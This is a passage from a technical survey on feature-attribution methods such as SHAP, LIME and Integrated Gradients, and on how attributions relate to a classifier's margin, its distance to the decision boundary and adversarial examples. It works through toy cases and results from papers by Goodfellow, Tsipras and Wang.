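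A further experiment tested whether attributions help an observer predict a model's answers. Four language models served as observers, predicting a decision model's answers to 55 notes, some of which contained only part of the required code words. Given log-odds SHAP values, the strongest observer mispredicted the answers to all ten notes that contained only one word of an AND pair. When Delaunay added the signs of the interactions, that observer predicted all ten correctly. Another observer improved from one correct answer to nine, but the other two barely improved. The SHAP values alone lacked information that the observers needed to predict the effect of a missing word.

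#### How well a sum of contributions fits

Completeness doesn't guarantee that the contributions of the remaining words will predict the output after some words are removed. Delaunay checked this on sentence pairs with a yes-or-no question, using *R*², the share of variation in the model's outputs that the additive fit explains. The median was 0.028 for probabilities and 0.333 for log-odds. Both are low, so an analyst cannot safely estimate the effect of removing several words by adding up their contributions. The difference between the medians doesn't show that log-odds fit better, because the two fits predict different quantities.

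#### Redundancy and typing errors

Redundancy may also make a label more stable. When Delaunay added typos to 20% of the longer content words, a small model changed its answer on 3% of triage notes, compared with 17% and 28% of inputs in the two sentence-pair benchmarks. Delaunay attributes this to the redundant clinical cues in the triage notes. But lowercasing the notes and removing punctuation changed 11% of the same model's triage answers, so any protection depended on the kind of edit.

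### Credit split among copies and fragments

Shapley values give equal credit to features that have equal values and interchangeable roles in the model. Suppose income contributes 1.0 to a loan applicant's score. If a developer stores the same income in four columns and the model averages them, each column contributes 0.25. The effective number of features rises from 1 to 4, although the score responds to income exactly as before.

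A copy of a feature can receive credit even if the model ignores it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces such results to how the analyst represents absent features. If absent features take fixed baseline values, an unused copy gets no credit. If the analyst instead averages over values that are plausible given the features still present, the copy and the original each get half the credit, because knowing one is as informative as knowing the other.

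The same convention can give every feature an equal contribution even when the model uses few of them. In one version, "present" means keeping only the training examples that match the input's value for that feature. If no other training example shares any of the input's values, adding any feature leaves only the input. The first feature added in each order then gets all the credit, and since every feature comes first equally often, all the contributions are equal.

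Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, and one of those had a very small weight. A tiny amount of noise in the data would make the values unique and give all ten features identical contributions. The effective number would then be 10, even though the model ignores seven of the features. Approximate matching reduces the problem, but the contributions then depend on how close a match the analyst requires.

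The size of each contribution can also depend on the units of the explanation. Language models process text in tokens, which are often fragments of words, and may split a blood pressure reading such as "68/40" into several pieces. Delaunay found that word and token attributions were about equally good at identifying influential text. Dividing words into tokens can therefore make a list of contributions longer and its entries smaller without weakening the evidence.

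*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) shows that in tabular data, dividing age into bands or encoding race in a particular way can change how important these features look. It warns that someone could use such choices to hide discrimination.

Grouping features can also mislead. If an analyst merges the contributions of +4 and −3 in case C, the result is a single contribution of +1, as in case A, which hides the conflict. The analyst also cannot always get a group's Shapley value by adding up those of its members. If three features are all required for an output of 1, each gets ⅓, but if two of them are treated as one feature, that pair gets ½ instead of ⅔.

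### Other baselines

Changing the baseline changes both the total attribution and how it is divided among features. Suppose a loan score is linear and an applicant differs from the average applicant on ten features, each of which contributes 0.1. The same applicant may differ from a typical applicant in the same occupation on only one feature. That feature still contributes 0.1 and the other nine contribute nothing, so the total falls from 1.0 to 0.1 and the effective number of features falls from 10 to 1. The score, the margin and the slope for every feature stay the same.

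*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) applied Integrated Gradients to a trained network on 1,000 test inputs, first with a baseline of zeros and then with the average value of each feature as the baseline. The contributions of several features shifted, although the network and the inputs were the same.

### Credit for features that cannot change the label

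Some researchers make the stronger criticism that SHAP can give credit to features that have no bearing on the prediction. *Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates this with a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their field of study and on whether they come from an urban home.

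For an honours student in science from an urban home, honours status alone guarantees the prediction. Yet when SHAP averages absent features over all their possible values, it gives honours status 0, the urban home 0.083 and science −0.5. Honours status gets 0 because its effects cancel. Adding it first lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1, but adding it after science raises the average from 0.5 to 1.

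A second tree differs only in its predictions for arts students without honours, which are 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7. For the same science student, the three contributions become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22. The change cannot affect this student's prediction, but it moves honours status from last place to first.

*Explainability is Not a Game* also reports a search through all functions of four yes-or-no features. One of the problems it lists occurred in more than 99% of these functions, but the extreme pattern in the student example, where only irrelevant features get credit, never occurred. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in a non-negligible number of cases across two publicly available decision trees.

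#### The reply: choose another value function

Defenders of Shapley values blame the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of present features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the known problems entirely to the choice of value function, and replaces the average prediction with the probability that the label stays the same when the absent features vary. In the student example, this gives honours status a score of 0.5 and the other features 0. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, while the new version did so in none.

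If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the new value function is essentially the old one, and the problems can return. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also propose a stricter version, which assigns 1 to a set of features if their values guarantee the label and 0 otherwise. This version always gives irrelevant features zero credit, but it can be much harder to compute.

Even with a fixed baseline, the contributions depend on which baseline is chosen. If the science student is compared with a humanities student who has no honours and a rural home, the Shapley values are 1 for honours status and 0 for the other two features. If the comparison is with an arts student who also has no honours and a rural home, the three values are −1.5, 1 and −2.5.

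The choice of value function matters beyond such small examples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared SHAP's rankings with those from the strict version on eleven datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1 with more weight on the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to zero on images of handwritten digits. The two value functions therefore often disagree, but these results do not establish which is more useful.

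The criticism is largely right for questions about label changes, because a feature's SHAP contribution can be nonzero when changing the feature cannot flip the label, and zero when it can. The strict version suits these questions better, but it discards the margin. In case B, any 51 of the 100 words guarantee a positive label, and the strict version gives each word 0.01. If every word's original contribution were ten times as large, six words would be enough and the prediction would be far from borderline, but each word would still get 0.01.

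### Checks for a genuinely diffuse prediction

Four checks can help an analyst tell whether weak contributions come from the classifier or from the explanation method. In case B, where 100 words each add 0.01 to the log-odds, the contributions should stay weak and evenly spread under the first three checks.

A contribution can look negligible as a probability but be substantial in log-odds, as in the stroke note. In case B, the effect is small on both scales, since removing one word lowers the log-odds by 0.01 and the probability by about 0.002. An analyst who changes the scale should recompute the Shapley values instead of converting them, and should be wary of log-odds when many altered inputs have probabilities near 0. Delaunay found that the log-odds version of Kernel SHAP identified influential words less well than the probability version on sentence pairs with a yes-or-no question,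 where saturation was not the problem.

Removing features jointly can show whether they are redundant. If they are, removing them together lowers the score by more than the sum of the separate drops. In case B, removing ten words together lowers the score by 0.10, exactly that sum. Shapley values are better than leave-one-out for choosing which features to remove, because leave-one-out tends to miss redundant ones. With five features, 32 model runs cover every combination.

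The measured interaction between words also depends on the scale. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from −4, so the prediction ends at *p* = 0.5. The interaction is zero in log-odds but +0.28 in probability, which could be mistaken for an AND rule. If the log-odds start from 0 instead, the interaction in probability is −0.28, which looks like redundancy.

The analyst can group related features, such as copies, word fragments and columns that encode the same fact, and then recompute the attribution. If the 100 words in case B form ten sentences of equal length, each sentence contributes 0.1 and the attribution remains even. If the method had split the credit among copies of one feature, most of it would now belong to a single group. Listing the positive and negative contributions within each group shows any conflict that the group's total would hide.

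The analyst should vary the baseline. If an attribution is diffuse under one baseline and concentrated under another, the two results reflect different comparisons, and the analyst should report what each one compares. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that reduce the dependence on a single baseline, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. But averaging can also create a diffuse result. If the attributions from ten baselines each give all the credit to a different feature, the average gives each of those features a tenth, so the analyst should inspect the separate attributions before combining them.

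## How contributions relate to the change that flips the label

A feature's contribution is how far it has moved the score from the base value. The flip distance is how far the features would have to move to bring the score down to the threshold. For a linear classifier, both have exact formulas, and comparing them shows what information about stability an attribution lacks.

### The flip distance of a linear classifier

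Suppose a linear score *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ exceeds the threshold by a margin *m*. Changing the input by δ changes the score by Σ *w*ᵢδᵢ, so the label flips when this sum reaches −*m*. Hölder's inequality limits the sum for a change of a given size:

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|\le\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The *p*-norm ‖δ‖ₚ is a measure of the size of the change, and each choice of *p* gives a different measure. The *q*-norm of the weights is its dual norm. A flip needs the left side to be at least *m*, so the change must have a size of at least *m*/‖*w*‖_q. Some change always reaches this limit exactly, which gives the flip distance:

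$$r_p=\frac{m}{\|w\|_q}$$

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives this formula as a special case of a guarantee for non-linear classifiers. Three choices of *p* cover most uses.

With *p* = ∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any single feature. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because the smallest change that flips the label moves every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score.

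With *p* = 1, the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the smallest change that flips the label alters only the feature with that weight.

With *p* = 2, the size of the change is its Euclidean (straight-line) length, a norm that is its own dual. The smallest change that flips the label moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

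All three treat a change of 1 as comparable across features, which is reasonable for pixels. For a loan application with income in pounds and age in years, the analyst has to rescale the features first, and the flip distance depends on the scaling chosen.

With several classes, the analyst computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class *j* by dividing the logit gap between the predicted class and *j* by the dual norm of the difference between their weights, then takes the smallest distance. The nearest boundary may not be with the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 0.5 and the weight difference has a dual norm of 1, its boundary is 0.5 away. If a third class trails by 1.0 and the dual norm is 10, its boundary is only 0.1 away.

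### Flip distances of the three film reviews

The three reviews introduced earlier have a base value of −0.5, a margin of 0.5 and contributions that sum to 1.0. Their flip distances also require weights and displacements from the baseline. Suppose the score is linear and its features can take any value:

- **Case A:** one feature has a weight of 1 and a displacement of 1.
- **Case B:** 100 features each have a weight of 0.1 and a displacement of 0.1.
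- **Case C:** two features have weights of 1 and −1 and displacements of 4 and 3.

All other weights are zero. The table gives the smallest change that brings the score to the threshold. The last row gives the chance that the label flips when independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to every feature.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of every feature (*p* = ∞) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
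| Change to one feature (*p* = 1) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance (*p* = 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Flips from random noise | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

The label in case B is ten times as fragile as the label in case A if every feature shifts, but ten times as robust if only one feature changes. Returning the one decisive feature in case A to the baseline flips the label, while returning any single feature in case B does not.

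Random noise affects the score equally in the two cases. Noise with standard deviation σ gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖*w*‖₂, which is 0.25 in both cases, so the margin is two standard deviations wide. Case C has a larger norm, √2, so its margin is only 1.4 standard deviations wide. The 100 small weights in case B make the label vulnerable only when the changes are coordinated.

A coordinated change can happen without an attacker. If the features were pixels, a slightly darker exposure would lower all of them together. But to flip the label at the flip distance of 0.05, the direction of the change must match the signs of the weights. If half the weights in case B were −0.1 and the displacements of those features also had the opposite sign, the contributions would be the same, but a uniform darkening would leave the score unchanged. The flip distance would then apply only to a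 pattern that darkens some pixels and brightens others.

Limits on the features can also rule out some flips. If every feature in case B must stay between 0 and 1, changing a single feature can't flip the label, because that would require a change of 5. Hein and Andriushchenko refined their result for inputs with such limits.

### Why contributions do not determine the distance

The contributions in case B would also be 0.01 if each weight were 1 and each displacement 0.01, or if each weight were 0.01 and each displacement 1. The attribution, the margin and every measure of concentration would be identical in all three versions, but the flip distances differ by a factor of 100 in each direction of comparison:

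| Weight × displacement | Shift of every feature | Change to one feature | Flips from noise (standard deviation 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × 1 | 0.5 | 50 | almost none |
| 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 1 × 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 42% |

A feature that strongly affects the score is especially easy to miss when its value is near the baseline. Suppose the score in case A also includes a feature with a weight of 10 that is at its baseline value. It contributes nothing, so the attribution still shows one decisive feature. Yet moving the new feature by 0.05 flips the label, while the feature with all the attribution would have to move by 0.5. The investment example from Ancona and colleagues shows the same difference between contribution and sensitivity.

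For a linear score, an analyst who knows the displacements can recover a feature's weight by dividing its contribution by its displacement, unless the feature is at its baseline, where both numbers are zero. In a text model that records only whether each word is present, every word in the review has a displacement of 1, so its contribution equals its weight. The contributions then show the effect of deleting words, but they don't show whether adding an absent word would flip the label.

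### Many small changes that add up

Case B is a small example of a well-known explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce them. Earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

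If a linear model has *n* weights with an average absolute size of *a*, moving every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε*an*. With ε = 0.05, *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, the change is 0.5, which equals the margin in case B. With 10,000 features and the same average weight, the change would be 50, even though each feature still moves by only 0.05.

That growth assumes the weights stay the same size as features are added, but they may well shrink. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, the effect of independent noise stays constant, but the effect of a coordinated shift still grows as √*n*.

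Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the training loss (the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer) with respect to the input, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For logistic regression, no other change that moves each feature by at most ε increases the loss more. With ε = 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error of a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

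The attack also worked on a neural network that classified images of all ten digits, which misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped. The error on attacked images was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, while training on attacked images reduced the error to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has no effect along any fixed direction on average, so noisy training examples rarely include the harmful combination of pixel changes.

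Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) quantified the difference between random and worst-case changes in *Robustness of classifiers*. To flip the label of a linear classifier with *d* features, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √*d* times as long as the shortest change that flips it. In case B, where the shortest flip has length 0.5, a random change typically needs a length of about 5. An input very close to the boundary can therefore keep its label under considerable random noise.

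Changes that are only slightly coordinated can be smaller than random ones and still flip the label. Fawzi and colleagues let an attacker choose the worst change within a random *k*-dimensional subspace, which reduces the factor from √*d* to √(*d*/*k*). An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions can therefore flip the label with a change only ten times as large as the shortest one, however many features there are. For non-linear classifiers, the result holds only if the decision boundary is not too curved.

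### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed how ordinary training can lead to this fragility. In their model of the data, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of *d* weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label.

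With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.2, a fifth of its natural standard deviation, towards the wrong label, the mean of the average changes from 0.1 to −0.1 and the accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.2 cannot change the sign of a feature that is either 1 or −1.

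The attribution for such a prediction can be misleading. The best classifier for these data has log-odds of 2.94*x*₁ + 0.2Σ*x*ᵢ, where *x*₁ is the strong feature and the sum covers the weak ones. When the true label is +1 and the baseline is zero, the strong feature usually contributes 2.94. A typical weak feature contributes about 0.16 in absolute value, and nearly half of the weak contributions oppose the label. The strong feature ranks first by a wide margin, but the weak features together contribute 18 on average.

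In a typical case the log-odds are therefore about 21, an extremely confident prediction. Removing the top-ranked feature does not change the label, but moving each weak feature by 0.12 in the direction that lowers the log-odds removes the entire margin. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 on the weak features would typically change the log-odds by only 0.7. A large margin does not protect against a coordinated shift if the sum of the absolute weights is also large, as it is in this example, at over 180.

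Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − *e* on these data has an accuracy of at most 19*e* against a shift of 2η. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19% right under attack, and more training data would not raise this limit. In their model, training a linear classifier on worst-case inputs makes it rely on the strong feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

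These data are artificial, and real features are rarely independent or so clearly divided into strong and weak. But Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Using only well-correlated pixels made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

The kind of change a classifier must withstand also affects how it weights the features. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) extends the model to rotations and translations, which can swap the strong feature with weak ones. The best classifier under such swaps gives equal weight to every position the strong feature can reach. The more positions there are, the more the weak features dilute the strong feature's influence.

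### Estimates for non-linear classifiers

In a non-linear classifier, the slopes change as the input moves. The simplest estimate of the flip distance ignores this and uses the gradient at the input in place of the weights:

$$r_p\approx\frac{m}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}$$

This first-order estimate can be too small or too large. For a score of *x*³ with a threshold of 0, the input *x* = 1 has a score of 1 and a slope of 3, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.33, but the true distance is 1. For a score of 1 − *x*² with the same threshold, the input *x* = 0.1 has a score of 0.99 and a slope of −0.2, so the estimated distance is 4.95, but the nearest boundary, at *x* = 1, is 0.9 away.

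The size of the error depends on the curvature. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) bounds the error of a first-order approximation to the loss by assuming a limit *L* on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The same reasoning applies to the score. If *g* is the length of the gradient, the true straight-line flip distance *r* satisfies

$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2+2Lm}-g}{L}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2Lm}}{L}$$

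where the upper limit exists only if *g*² ≥ 2*Lm*. With *g* = *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the first-order estimate is 0.5 and the true distance may be anywhere from 0.41 to 1. With a margin of 0.05, the estimate is 0.05 and the range narrows to between 0.049 and 0.051.

Other things being equal, the estimate is most accurate for borderline predictions, because the input is close to the boundary. A small gradient can cancel this advantage. If *g* is 0.1 instead of 1, the estimated distance for a margin of 0.05 is 0.5, but the inequality guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.23 and gives no upper limit.

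Hein and Andriushchenko account for curvature by dividing the margin by the largest gradient within a chosen radius of the input. The label cannot flip within the resulting distance or the radius, whichever is smaller. Using only gradients near the input matters because a classifier may be flat around most inputs and steep only near the boundary. In their experiments, limits on the slope near the input were up to eight times smaller than limits that held everywhere, and so gave stronger guarantees.

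Finding the largest nearby gradient is hard in a deep network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also bounds the flip distance by the margin divided by this gradient's size, but estimates that size by random sampling. If the sample misses the steepest point, the result is too optimistic and no longer a guarantee.

*DeepFool*, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), searches for a change that flips the label and measures its size. It repeats the first-order estimate until the label changes. At each step, it computes the gradient, treats the classifier as linear around the current point, and moves to where the boundary would then be.

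Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested *DeepFool* on six networks. The changes it made to images were on average about a fifth as long as those made by the fast gradient sign method, and about a tenth as long or less on ImageNet photographs. Curvature is only part of the reason, because the comparison also favored *DeepFool*. They gave the fast gradient sign method a single step size for all images, large enough to flip the label of 90% of them, and they measured changes by straight-line distance, although that method limits the largest change to any pixel.

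When a search finds a change that flips the label, the flip distance is at most the size of that change, but a smaller change may also work. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the exact problem has no closed-form solution and that current iterative solvers return only upper bounds. A poor search therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is, a problem that *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attributes to weak attacks and badly chosen settings.

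Gradients don't help with decision trees, because a tree's score is constant between splits. For ensembles of trees, *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) instead uses the margin and a distance based on how the trees divide the inputs to guarantee that inputs near a high-margin input keep its label. However, a score near zero does not show that an input is close to where the two classes are truly equally likely.

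### Margins and gradients in recent experiments

Measuring the flip distance of every input takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether the margin alone is a good substitute. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the two in 32 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. For each of 10,000 test images, they ran an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point and recorded the distance to that point.

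In 30 of the 32 classifiers, the margin and the distance ranked the images similarly, with Kendall rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.85 (1 means identical rankings). In the other two, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.43. Based on the formula for the flip distance, the results may vary because ranking by margin works if the gradient has a similar size at every input, but fails if some inputs with large margins also have steep gradients.

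For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to use the classifier's internal features to predict the distance to the boundary, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. They did not propose the margin as a guide for classifiers with ordinary training, where nearly every input can be so close to the boundary that the distances mean little. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) makes the same reservation in work on tissue images.

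Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, instead tested mild everyday changes, applying slight rotation, brightening, noise, contrast, blur and image compression to four image datasets. They proved that a label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the straight-line distance the logits move. This bound follows from the same dual-norm formula, applied to logits instead of pixels. The margin is one logit minus another, so its weights are 1 and −1, and their norm is √2.

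Labels flipped mostly on images with small margins. The size of the change to an image was a poor guide to whether its label would flip. On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, compression changed the pixels about half as much as brightening did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels, while brightening flipped 2.8%. A flip distance describes the worst direction, and two changes of the same size can point in very different directions.

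Kalita and Singh also used the margin to certify labels as stable under all six changes. They measured how far the logits moved on a separate set of images and set a margin threshold that these movements would rarely exceed. With an allowed error of 5%, the method certified 23% of images on average across 84 runs, and in the worst run only 0.3% of images were both certified and flipped. The certificate is of little use for borderline predictions, because the threshold is designed to exclude small margins. It also covers only the six changes, not the worst possible change.

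The margin divided by the gradient is more informative than the gradient alone. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) treats a larger average gradient of the loss as a sign of greater sensitivity. But *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) found that training on attacked images, which normally makes a classifier more robust, increased the average gradient of the loss.

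Saturation may explain this apparent contradiction. With two classes, the size of the cross-entropy loss gradient is the size of the log-odds gradient times 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.01 at *p* = 0.99 and 0.4 at *p* = 0.6. A less confident classifier can therefore have a larger loss gradient even if its log-odds change much less with the input. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using logits, and its guarantee depends on the ratio of the margin to the local bound on the slope.

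### Boundary attributions

If slopes near the boundary determine the flip distance, an attribution could measure contributions relative to the boundary instead of a black image or an average applicant. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) proposes two methods based on this idea. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular to the decision boundary, which is the direction of the shortest change that flips the label.

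In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary everywhere. Many neural networks are linear only within separate, flat-sided regions of the input space. The gradient is constant within each region but can change abruptly at its edge, and the decision boundary consists of flat segments in different regions. If the nearest segment is outside the input's own region, the gradient at the input may be perpendicular to the extension of another segment, in a place where there is no boundary.

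Wang and colleagues proved that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance near the input, the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the closest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. A short distance therefore helps, as it does for the first-order estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the two gradients are similar if the network's gradients change abruptly.

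Wang and colleagues' first method, the Boundary-based Saliency Map, reports the gradient at the closest boundary point. Their second, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, uses that point as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. Finding the exact closest point is intractable for large networks, so they ran three attacks and used the closest label-changing point that any of them found.

The second method changes the meaning of the contributions. At the boundary the score equals the threshold, so if the score is the log-odds, or the difference between the top two logits, the contributions sum to the margin. For a linear score with straight-line distance, feature *i* gets

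$$\phi_i=m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The single feature in case A gets 0.5, and each of the 100 features in case B gets 0.005. Displacements from the old baseline no longer matter, so the steep feature that was hidden in case A, with a weight of 10 compared with 1, now gets 0.495 of the total 0.5. The method thus identifies the features that can flip the label most easily.

But the contributions no longer show the conflict in case C. Both features get +0.25, because moving either one towards the boundary lowers the score. The contributions also don't show the flip distance, since multiplying all the weights by one factor and the margin by another changes the distance but not the shares, so the analyst has to report the distance that the search found alongside the attribution.

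Wang and colleagues first tested whether ordinary gradients are closer to boundary gradients in robust networks. They used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, all correctly classified. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a normally trained network and 0.41 to 2.25 for three networks trained on attacked images. This only partly supports their argument, because the distance also shrinks when both gradients get shorter, even if the angle between them stays the same.

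Wang and colleagues then checked whether the attributions fell on the labelled object in each ImageNet photograph. In the ordinary network, 87% of the attributions inside the object's bounding box were positive with Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients from a fixed baseline. The share of total attribution inside the box rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, slightly below the 0.55 achieved by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. The Boundary-based Saliency Map was no better than the ordinary gradient on most measures. They concluded that a single boundary segment may not capture enough of the relevant features.

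Comparing an attribution with a box around the object is a reasonable test of whether the attribution looks sensible to a person, but a network may rely on the background, and pixels outside the box may flip the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect. A more direct test would change the features with the largest boundary contributions and record how soon the label flips, separately for borderline and confident predictions.

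## What attributions do as an input approaches the decision boundary

In a linear classifier, contributions change gradually as an input approaches the decision boundary, and they need not reach zero there. In case B, the shift of 0.05 that lowers the score to the threshold halves each of the 100 contributions, so they still sum to 0.5. A reader who did not know the base value could not tell from them that the label was about to flip.

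With a non-linear classifier, the result depends much more on the attribution method and its settings.

### Contributions that stay the same at every distance

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, tested SHAP and LIME on a function that jumps at *x*₁ = 0:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1>0\\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1\le 0\end{cases}$$

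They fixed *x*₂ at 2, so the score is 8 to the right of the jump and −4 to the left. With a threshold of 0, the label then depends only on the sign of *x*₁. Absent features take values drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Feature 1's attribution stays the same as the input approaches the jump, even though a tiny change in the feature flips the label there. Its Shapley value is 3.75 everywhere on the right and −3.75 everywhere on the left, and its LIME contribution is also constant on each side. Both methods replace absent features with draws from the whole population. Half of the draws have a negative *x*₁ whether the input is at 0.1 or at 2, so replacing feature 1 changes the score equally often. The margin doesn't show the distance to the jump either, because the score is constant on each side.

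Neighbourhood SHAP, the alternative that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose, gives each draw a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the input and σ is a bandwidth that the analyst chooses. With a bandwidth of 1, feature 1 gets these contributions:

| Value of *x*₁ | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.1 |

Far from the jump, nearly all the heavily weighted draws are on the same side as the input, so replacing feature 1 rarely changes the score.

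Neighbourhood SHAP's contributions sum to the score minus the average score near the input, so their total also changes with the bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks, the total and every contribution approach zero. A small contribution can therefore mean that the boundary is far away or that the bandwidth is narrow. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing each contribution by the sum of their absolute values before comparing results, but that removes the information about the total.

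Fitting a linear model to the function near the input causes a different problem. For *x*₁ between −0.4 and 0, such a model gave feature 2 a clearly positive contribution, although increasing *x*₂ lowers the score there. At *x*₂ = 2, the slope for feature 2 is −4 to the left of the jump and 8 to the right. The average slope becomes positive once more than about a third of the neighbourhood is to the right of the jump.

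Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the SHAP values of neighbouring inputs, and they prove a limit on how abruptly it can change. In their example, however, positive contributions from one side of the jump cancel equally large negative ones from the other, so feature 1 gets almost no credit where a small change in it would flip the label. They acknowledge that smoothing can misrepresent how the model behaves at the input being explained.

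### The size of the neighbourhood

Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a contribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's prediction of bike rentals on an unusually warm day. Ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive contribution, matching its correlation of 0.47 with rentals over all days. With a narrow bandwidth, the contribution was negative, matching the slightly negative correlation (−0.08) among days of similar temperature. They recommend plotting the contributions over a range of bandwidths, since trying another bandwidth requires no extra runs of the model.

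The equivalent setting in LIME is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the input. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) examined its effect on a function of two features, *x* and *y*. Class 1 occupies a band of *x* values with class 0 on both sides, so only *x* affects the label. With kernel widths of 1 and 2, LIME gave similar explanations for an input well inside class 0. For two inputs near the edges of the band, the contribution it assigned to *x* differed considerably between the two widths.

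A simplified version shows why. Suppose the probability of class 1 is 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. An analyst draws points from a normal distribution around the input, with standard deviation *s*, and fits a linear model to them. The coefficient of *x* is the average slope of the function over the neighbourhood:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}-e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}\right)$$

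The first term comes from the left edge of the band, where the probability rises, and the second from the right edge, where it falls. For an input at *x* = −0.9, just inside the left edge, the coefficient is 1.47 when *s* = 0.25, 0.33 when *s* = 1 and 0.07 when *s* = 2. The wider neighbourhoods dilute the effect of the left edge and include more of the right edge, whose opposite effect offsets it. The flip distance is 0.1 in all three cases. At the centre of the band the coefficient is zero for every width, although *x* alone determines the label.

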